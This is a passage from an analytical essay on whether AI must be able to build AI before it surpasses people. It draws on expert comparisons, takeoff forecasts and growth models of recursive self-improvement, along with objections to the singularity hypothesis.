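Chiang thinks civilisations do improve themselves. People invent writing, arithmetic and laboratories, and later generations use these to invent more, though no individual's brain improves much. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to Chiang, mostly agrees with him about this. But the point counts against the first premise, because it means that people working together regularly produce things that none of them could have produced or even understood alone.

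Hall had reached a similar view fourteen years earlier but drawn a very different conclusion. He was looking for "universality", a level of ability at which a mind could keep improving without limit. Most of the evidence seemed discouraging, since chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI and people's own learning slows once they grow up. But the scientific community doesn't appear to have such a limit. Its members die, forget things and cling to bad theories, but it eventually replaces both the members and the theories. Hall suggests that the average person may fall just below universality while science as a whole is above it. He concludes that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can also build one that emulates a scientific community.

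The first premise overlooks that many AIs together could exceed humans even if no single AI does. Suppose engineers can never make an AI better than a good human scientist. They could still run 100,000 of them, give them a library and let them argue. Such a community might learn faster than all the human scientists in the world. Engineers would have built it from machines that the premise allows, without any AI designing a better AI.

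The difficulty is the one Salvaggio raised about copies of a single model. Hall has a similar worry, that a scientist who never died might get permanently stuck in a wrong opinion. Mavericks like Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when most geologists dismissed it, help correct such errors. In a community of identical copies, a potential maverick would make the same mistakes as everyone else. Engineers could train different members on different data, though nobody knows how much difference would be enough to prevent this.

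Hall expected any takeoff to be slow, since it would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. But programming turned out to be one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well, so even a careful analyst can be badly wrong about which abilities will come first.

### Why AI would succeed where people fail

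If people can't build anything above the human level, then the first AI to build something above it must itself be at or below that level. Together, the two premises therefore have the strange implication that this AI can do something that people at least as intelligent as it can't.

One way to defend the first premise is with a general principle that no mind can design a greater one. Yampolskiy outlines a proof of this. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, and it rewrites itself into a version that can. The rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof changes the meaning of "can solve" halfway through, from solving a problem as one is to solving it by becoming or building something else. In the second sense, AlphaZero's engineers would count as the best chess players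 in the world because they could build AlphaZero. The principle, if true, would also apply to AI as well as people. AI would then never surpass people, and it would be misleading to say that it won't do so *until* it can build AI.

Walsh's discussion of tipping points has the same problem. He argues that if self-improvement takes off at some level of intelligence, that level is probably not below the human one, or people could simulate a machine at that level and start the process today. It is doubtful that they could, since people are far more intelligent than mice and still can't build a working mouse brain. He then says the level might be well above the human one, in which case people might not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it. That is possible, but then an AI no more intelligent than people couldn't build one either.

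Anyone who thinks AI could succeed must therefore say what it has that people lack. According to Yampolskiy, an AI needs no sleep, could absorb everything ever published, and can be copied and edited. These are mostly advantages of quantity. If some advance takes a million researcher-years, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers would need 500 years, while a million AIs, each working ten times as fast as a person, would need about five weeks. This is a difference in speed, whereas the first premise says that people *cannot* do it, though the difference between 500 years and never may not matter much to anyone alive today.

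A better defence of the argument relies on the specialist imagined earlier, an AI that is superhuman only at AI research. People might be able to build that specialist even if they could not build an AI that surpasses them at everything, and the specialist could then build the more general AI. This version avoids the contradiction, but it requires AI research to be unusually easy to score. To train the specialist, people must be able to tell good AI research from bad, and if they can do that well enough, they can probably do the same for much of physics, medicine and engineering, where the work is similar.

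## Whether human-led development could get there

The main alternative to the claim is that people will keep improving AI, using AI as a tool, until it surpasses them. Nobody has shown that this is impossible in principle. The claim therefore depends on how far human-led development has come and whether it is likely to stall.

### Where AI already matches or beats experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful comparisons between AI and human experts, reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with the control group,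 AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7.

The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks to prepare and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that could show what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which may have been due to chance.

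AI's advantage seems to have come from volume, so in Yang's terms it outworked the debaters more than it surpassed them. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how much opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate.

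A charity might not care about the difference. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But these were paid volunteers typing to strangers, and canvassers normally speak to people face to face. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. When participants in the charity experiment got a new chance to donate about four and a half months after their conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. AI therefore beats experts at persuading strangers by text, but that is only part of a canvasser's job.

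In software, the best-known comparison is METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was a few minutes in 2023. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives about two hours and 42 minutes for an OpenAI coding model in November 2025. Todd gives 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, although METR's later figure is about 12. People directed the development of all these models.

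This measure is relevant to whether AI can do most paid intellectual work, but success half the time is a low standard for an employee. For an 80% success rate, Todd puts Opus 4.6's horizon at only one hour. The tasks are also tidier than most of what researchers do, and he thinks researchers can hand over less than half of their work to AI with these abilities.

Hacking provides more dramatic examples, but fewer of them compare AI directly with humans. The OpenAI model that broke into another company's computers was clearly skilled. However, no human team attempted the same break-in under the same conditions, so the incident doesn't show that AI is better than the best human hackers.

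In mathematics, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contestants are school pupils, and five of them got full marks. By October 2026 OpenAI was releasing hundreds of research manuscripts, and even Klainerman accepts many of the results. If one of those results answers a question no mathematician had been able to answer, then AI has outdone all of humanity, but only on that one question, which people had asked.

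None of these systems comes close to Good's standard of far surpassing any person at every intellectual activity, let alone outdoing humanity as a whole. But people have repeatedly built systems that beat experts at difficult tasks, including some, such as persuasion, that are not games or puzzles with a correct answer.

### How much AI's help changes the date

To estimate how much AI's help might speed up progress, suppose AI will surpass people once it gains another 30 points on a capability index, and that it gains 15 points a year without further help from AI. The 30 is invented, because no score marks the point where AI surpasses people, but the 15 is realistic. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year on the company's own index before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 a year from then on, 1.86 times as fast.

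At 15 points a year, gaining the remaining 30 points would take two years. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace, or 28.5 points a year, it would take about 1.05 years. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, or 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI's contribution, progress would run at 1.18 times the old pace, or 17.7 points a year, and the wait would be about 1.7 years. AI's help would therefore bring the date forward by about eight months.

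METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3. Keeping AI's share at 80%, those figures give:

| Pace compared with before | Wait with AI's help | Wait without it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.54 years | 1.89 years | 4 months |
| 1.9 times | 1.05 years | 1.69 years | 8 months |
| 3 times | 0.67 years | 1.43 years | 9 months |

On these assumptions, AI's help changes when AI surpasses people but not whether it does.

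The old pace already included some help from AI, since engineers had coding assistants in 2024 and models were generating training data. Without that help, progress would presumably be slower than 15 points a year, though nobody knows by how much. But METR also warns, according to Infobae, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case people's normal pace could be faster than the calculation assumes.

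The answer changes if progress slows toward a halt. Suppose the supply of new chips ends and the unassisted pace halves every year. People would gain 15 points in the first year, 7.5 in the second and 3.75 in the third, getting ever closer to a total of 30 but never reaching it. If AI's help made every year 1.9 times as productive, they would gain 28.5 points in the first year and the remaining 1.5 early in the second. AI's help would then determine whether AI ever surpassed people, but people could still choose every experiment and judge every result, so AI would not have to build AI on its own.

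The index could also miss important skills, since an AI might gain all 30 points on its easily graded tasks and still be poor at choosing research questions. The slope for a single company can mislead too. Claude Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but Todd says outside estimates put it roughly on trend for the industry. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, and any extra speed from that would end once it caught them.

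### Who expects progress to stall

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow from about 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, summarises his argument that the main driver of recent gains has been inference scaling, which means spending more compute on each answer so that the model can reason for longer. A developer can raise that spending a hundredfold quite quickly from almost nothing, but the next hundredfold increase is much harder to pay for. Reinforcement learning faces a similar limit, according to the essay, because companies can probably keep scaling it up at the recent rate for only about another year.

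A slowdown of this kind would not stop progress. In the essay's example, time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. Two years at the faster rate is nearly seven doublings, which multiplies horizons by about 116, compared with about 11 at the slower rate. Even after the slowdown, models would have horizons about ten times as long as they would have had without the fast period, and they would still be improving. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to expect later dates, but a weak reason to think that human-led development will never produce AI that can surpass or replace humans.

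METR looked for signs of a stall at Anthropic and, according to thezvi, saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Twelve months is also too short to test Ord's prediction properly.

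Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little from text about how the physical world works. He wants to build systems that learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict what will happen and use those predictions to plan.

If LeCun is right, many current forecasts are far too optimistic. But he is proposing that people invent something better, so he is also counting on human-led development. In 2012 no program could beat a professional Go player on equal terms, and people changed that by designing better methods. A failure of language models would be a bigger setback for automated research in the near future than for human-led development, since today's AI research agents are language models. They might still help to find the missing idea, but they would have whatever weakness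 LeCun has identified.

### Forecasts that separate the two routes

Most forecasts of superhuman AI give a date without saying how much of the work people will do. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) is an exception. It assumes that a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the best human coder at the programming involved in AI research but is much faster and cheaper, will arrive in March 2027. It then estimates how long each later step would take if people did all the software research, and how long it would take with AI doing much of it.

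| Step | People alone (median) | People alone (80% range) | With AI (median dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no wait | 1.5 to 10 years | March to July 2027 |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | July to November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | November 2027 to April 2028 |

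People alone would need more than a century if the medians are simply added, while AI would cut that to about a year. If that is right, AI's help matters far more than in the 30-point example.

However, the human-only estimates assume severe restrictions: people cannot use the superhuman coder they have just built, buy more chips, hire more researchers or do a larger training run than the one that produced the coder. The century is an estimate of how long a fixed group of people would take by improving software alone, whereas real companies could also spend more on hardware. The estimate is also very uncertain. It ranges from 2.4 years to a million, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied heavily on intuition. But even under these restrictions, their median forecast is that people would get there eventually.

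At the forecast's superhuman-coder stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland usually imagine elite human scientists still directing large teams of AI agents. They guess that the agents would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research overall only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would have to decide what to try next.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced these estimates within the year, puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. METR's findings at Anthropic support an earlier date. thezvi calculates that the doubling has arrived several months ahead of the original scenario.

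Todd's forecast covers an earlier stage. In spring 2026 he wrote that if existing trends continued, they would probably lead to something like AGI (artificial general intelligence, with roughly the range of human abilities) and an intelligence explosion in three to four years. An acceleration could shorten this to one or two. He thought then that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, so the longer forecast depends mainly on people and a growing supply of compute.

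These forecasts suggest that the answer depends on how high the standard is. Within several years, human-led development could plausibly produce AI that does most paid intellectual work better than people do. Building AI that greatly exceeds everyone at everything, without AI's help, might take longer than anyone alive today will live.

### Brain emulation and other routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses several routes that don't require inventing a better learning algorithm. One is whole brain emulation, in which technicians would preserve a human brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan each slice in fine detail. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the scans, and a powerful computer would run it. Nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thought, as long as the copy reproduced what the neurons do.

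An emulation would be a machine that people had built without needing an AI to design it. It would be no more intelligent than the original brain, but it could run faster, and its operators could make thousands of copies. But this route has little bearing on current forecasts. Bostrom thought emulation was at least 15 years away, because it needed better scanning, better software to interpret the scans and a lot of computing power.

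He also considers improving people. He estimates that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points, though the children would take two decades to grow up and start work. He finds brain-computer implants less promising, since healthy people can already get most of the benefits from a screen and a keyboard. Better-organised networks of people and machines could make humanity more capable, but he doubts that this alone would lead to superintelligence.

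These methods would produce more capable people, not AI that surpasses them. But the people who design AI could use them to improve their own abilities, so anyone who argues that human designers will eventually reach their limit has to explain why those designers couldn't raise it.

### Neither autonomous nor free of AI

Frontier developers all combine human and automated work. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the state of the field as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to Scientific American. A year later, METR found much the same arrangement at Anthropic, with AI improving larger parts of its successor.

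AI can do part of the research needed to build AI while people do the rest. If AI surpasses people while they still share the work, the claim that it must first be able to build AI on its own will turn out to be false, because people will still have been making essential decisions. A weaker claim, that AI will not surpass people until it does a large share of the research, could still be true. But it is much less reassuring, because AI already does a large share of some of that research.

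The mixed arrangement may not last long. thezvi quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happened and AI surpassed people in 2028, the order of events would not prove that AI had to build AI first, because human-led research might have reached the same point a year or two later.

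## Whether a singularity needs AI to improve itself

AI could gradually surpass people while human researchers stayed in charge, and this wouldn't have to lead to a singularity. A singularity requires progress to accelerate. Most people who expect one think it will come from an intelligence explosion, which by definition requires AI that improves AI. But that leaves open whether the AI must do this alone, and whether something else could cause a singularity.

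### The feedback loop

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion has one feedback loop. Research makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI. If AI does the research, more AI means more researchers, who improve the software faster. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps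 growing.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The two researchers need to write three papers, which takes them a month and a half. Every doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

The returns to research, *r*, determine which of these happens. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. For efficiency to double once, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

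2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − 0.891), or about 110 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the next two take about 16 and 22 months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take a little over six years if *r* is 1.2 and more than 50 years if it is 0.7.

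A process that slows down can still be very fast at first. The chips used to train a frontier model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterward, so Eth and Davidson think full automation might quickly cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the doubling time started at one month, AI software would become about 30 times as efficient in under a year, even with an *r* of 0.7.

### Estimates of *r*

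To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, in how little data it needs | 1.6 |
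| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |

These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better tools around a finished model and entirely new abilities. Eth and Davidson allow for these and guess that *r* is currently between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more chips to experiment with, while the loop in the model has to run on a fixed number. If *r* were 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. If it were 2, each would take about 30% less time, and a process whose first doubling took 12 months would reach infinity in less than three and a half years.

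The data cannot show which is closer to the truth. *r* depends on how much research went into each improvement, but Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition measured this by counting the researchers in the field, regardless of their ability. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for *r* in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that all include values above and below 1, and warns that the measures of research and its results are very imperfect.

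*r* also can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to what software can do with a given set of chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson puts the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. So Davidson takes an explosion seriously but thinks it would probably be much smaller than the equation allows.

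### If people still do some of the work

In the model so far, AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The formula from the discussion of Anthropic's staff polls then becomes 1 / (1 − *f*), which is the most that automating that share can speed up research. The limit is a factor of 2 if AI does 50% of the work, 10 if it does 90%, and 100 if it does 99%.

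AI research could therefore speed up enormously before AI can build AI on its own. A laboratory that had automated 90% of its research could do ten years' work in one, even if people still chose every research question and judged every result. To outsiders, this might look just like an intelligence explosion.

The laboratory could not accelerate without limit, though. Once the automated work is instant, improving the AI further saves no time, because the tenth of the work that humans do still takes as long as before. New ideas also keep getting harder to find. With *r* at 1.2 and research effort no longer growing, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.78 times as long as the one before. To accelerate again, the laboratory would have to automate some of the remaining work. Going from 90% to 99% would speed up research by another factor of ten, as much as automating the first 90% did, but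 in this model only full automation removes the limit.

That conclusion depends on AI being unable to do the remaining human work. It might be able to do that work, but inefficiently. Suppose AI takes 50 times as long as a person to choose a good experiment, so the laboratory leaves the choice to people. After six doublings in speed, AI is faster than they are, and the limit disappears. But AI could have run the whole process slowly from the beginning, so the example doesn't show that a singularity can happen without autonomous AI generation.

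AI could also make a fixed amount of human judgment go further. Suppose a scientist can assess ten proposals a week. Agents could run small trials of 1,000 ideas and give her the ten most promising. She works no faster, but each hour of her time produces more progress. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a formula such as

research = *H*^(1 − *f*) × *M*^*f*

where *H* is the amount of human work and *M* the amount of AI work. If *f* is 0.9, doubling the AI work always multiplies research by 1.87, however much AI work there already is. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − *f*) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates without limit whenever *r* is greater than 1/*f*. That means above 1.11 if *f* is 0.9, and above 2 if *f* is 0.5.

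Under this formula, research stops without people because *H* is then zero. The AI therefore cannot build AI on its own, yet growth can still be explosive. Whether full autonomy is necessary depends on what people contribute. More AI work can make up for a shortage of people if their job is to pick the best of many ideas that agents can test easily. But if people are needed to notice that a whole line of research has failed, more AI work may only produce more of the same failure, as it did when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers.

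### Whether today's feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strong the loop is now. They ask whether AI's contribution alone would keep progress accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. For that to happen, three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1: the returns to research, the effect of a more capable model on research effort, and the effect of more efficient software on a model's capability.

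They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity, how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research, then has to be at least 15%. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research about twice as productive. This is the same condition as in the simple model, where a doubling of efficiency doubled the number of researchers.

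They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents came into use. Doubling efficiency would then make research only about one and a half times as productive, but the next doubling would take twice as much research. Each doubling would therefore take roughly a third longer than the last unless companies kept adding people and chips.

This is compatible with the doubling of speed that METR measured at Anthropic, because AI can make progress much faster without making it fast enough to keep accelerating by itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models self-improvement like the spread of a disease, with a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. Progress can be rapid while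 the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole development process. Using that estimate in their formula raises the returns to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. Research resources may also have grown faster, which would push the threshold back up. For example, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

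Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say the 9% figure has been rising. Two of them wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself in September, but weak evidence about the following year.

They also describe how an acceleration might start and then stall. Suppose an AI system spends half its compute on one process and half on another, and AI researchers can improve only the first. Even if they make the first process need no compute at all, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient. This could easily happen if AI is much better at research whose results are quick to check, such as making code run faster, than at designing new kinds of network.

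An acceleration might also affect only the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, so it could produce something like the specialist imagined earlier, which is superhuman at AI research but not at medicine or law.

### Chips and training time

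In the simple model, research depends only on researchers, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

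*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how well researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company hires more people when chips become relatively expensive, and its research doesn't suffer, the two are good substitutes. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do. If an idea can only be tested at full scale, better software will not much reduce the compute that experiments need, because the models will keep getting bigger.

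Eth and Davidson think that AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a given size. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. With plenty of AI labour, a laboratory could check every experiment for bugs before running it and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. But Eth and Davidson concede that these methods might not fully make up for the shortage, which is one reason they lower their estimate of *r*.

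Training takes time as well as chips. If each new model needs several months of training, even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for its successor. Eth and Davidson reply that a laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. For example, if software became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. This would probably work for a while, but it would have to keep working forever for the growth model to reach infinity.

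### Why infinite growth needs ever-shorter generations

Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that in the usual equations, every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a developer has to finish one system before it can help produce the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero quickly enough.

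If every generation of AI takes at least a month, at most 1,200 of them fit into a century. Each improves AI by a finite amount, so AI's capability is still finite at the end, however large the improvements are. If the first generation takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the times approach zero too slowly for their total to stay finite.

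The size of each improvement matters much less than how fast generation times shrink. If they shrink fast enough, AI's capability can reach infinity in a finite time even if the improvements get smaller, as long as they add up to an unlimited total. Large improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

In the earlier example with *r* at 1.2, the time per doubling falls to three months after about seven years and to about three weeks after 24 doublings. For the curve to reach infinity at 110 months, the doubling time must then fall to seconds and keep falling. One generation of AI might bring several doublings, so generation time isn't quite the same as doubling time. But if training a successor always takes at least a few weeks, the curve will never become vertical.

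Ord leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and he considers this more likely. Suppose AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, AI would outgrow any fixed exponential rate, but it would never become infinite.

He thinks an explosion might have several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times stop falling, progress is exponential again, at machine speed. Eventually it levels off, perhaps because the hardware, the data or the whole approach to AI has reached its limits.

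The second phase would be enough for a singularity, which needs progress to accelerate but not to become infinite. Much of this phase could happen before AI could do the research alone, because it would take place while AI was still taking over the work. Ord also points out that if progress became ten times faster and stayed at that speed, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate, with many of the same dangers, even though the curve would keep its basic shape.

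His analysis also limits what we can infer from measurements such as the 9% figure. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the feedback, which could become weaker or stronger than it is today. Measurements near the threshold are especially uninformative, because a small error could change the prediction from a slowdown to an explosion.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the growth that an intelligence explosion requires is very unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticizes an ambitious version of the idea, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which its supporters haven't provided.

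One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became 18 times less productive, so they had to spend far more on it.

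The feedback model already includes this effect, since *r* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that *r* has been about 7 for computing hardware, though they say it may be somewhat too high. If the estimate is roughly right, ideas in chip design did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop an explosion if better chips had automatically supplied more chip designers. Thorstad can fairly reply that today's high returns may not last through many rounds of improvement. Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall, so they and Thorstad disagree about how far AI would get before it does.

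Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If developers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's component processes but not the rest, he says, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast. The same formula applies to partly automated research. Bottlenecks are a good objection to unlimited growth but a weaker one to a large acceleration, since a tenfold speedup would be enough to overwhelm most institutions. The objection also holds only if nothing can substitute for the slow part.

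He also worries about physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts count strongly against an explosion that depends on better hardware, but less against one that depends on better software for existing chips. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above human ability, because humans are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, only the first on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

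Thorstad's most interesting objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

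Part of the answer to Thorstad's objection is that whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means exponential growth in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. There may be no correct scale for intelligence. That weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also weakens the claim he is attacking, because "a thousand times as intelligent as a person" may have no definite meaning. The feedback model avoids this problem by measuring how much research a given set of chips can do.

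Thorstad makes a stronger case against Chalmers's argument for the proportionality thesis, which links intelligence to design ability. Chalmers argues that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, is little evidence of what would happen after many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

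Thorstad's objections make infinite or near-infinite growth look unlikely, and Ord reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. But neither argument gives much reason to rule out a few years of very rapid progress.

### Acceleration without AI research

Growth has accelerated before without any AI. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the human population grew faster the larger it was over the past million years. Kremer's explanation is that more people had more ideas, and better technology allowed the world to support more people. This is the same loop as in the AI model, but with people as the researchers. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Instead, birth rates fell and growth slowed. The example shows that a singularity doesn't need AI in principle, and that a curve that fits a long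 stretch of history can still give very wrong predictions.

Modern growth models replace the extra people with machines. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because nobody is free to operate them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider what happens if machines can do all the work of producing goods. Output is then *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each machine produces. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output in new machines and a share *δ* of existing machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate *sA* − *δ*.

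Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy invests a quarter of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 5% a year. Suppose also that human researchers make the machines 2% more productive each year. Output grows by about 7% a year at first, 17% after 35 years and 37% after 70. Growth accelerates indefinitely, although people still do all the research and no AI designs another AI.

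In this example, the economy accelerates while technology improves at a steady 2%. This could fall short of a singularity if the term is defined by the pace of technological change, though an economy growing by 37% a year would break with earlier history. The example also requires machines that can do every job except research, and these may be harder to build than they sound. If even one essential job still needed people, it could limit output, just as human work limits partly automated research.

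Aghion, Jones and Jones also consider an economy in which machines do the research. Technology can then improve itself through the machines it makes possible, and growth may become infinite by a finite date. That version does need automated research, but the machines could be improving batteries, crops and factories as well as AI.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus asks how easily computers can substitute for other inputs, especially labour. If they substitute easily enough, cheaper computing makes economic growth accelerate, even if AI does no research. If they don't, the work that computers can't do limits growth. Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in economic data, such as a rising share of income going to the owners of capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. He wrote before the present generation of AI agents, so his conclusion may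 be more outdated than his method.

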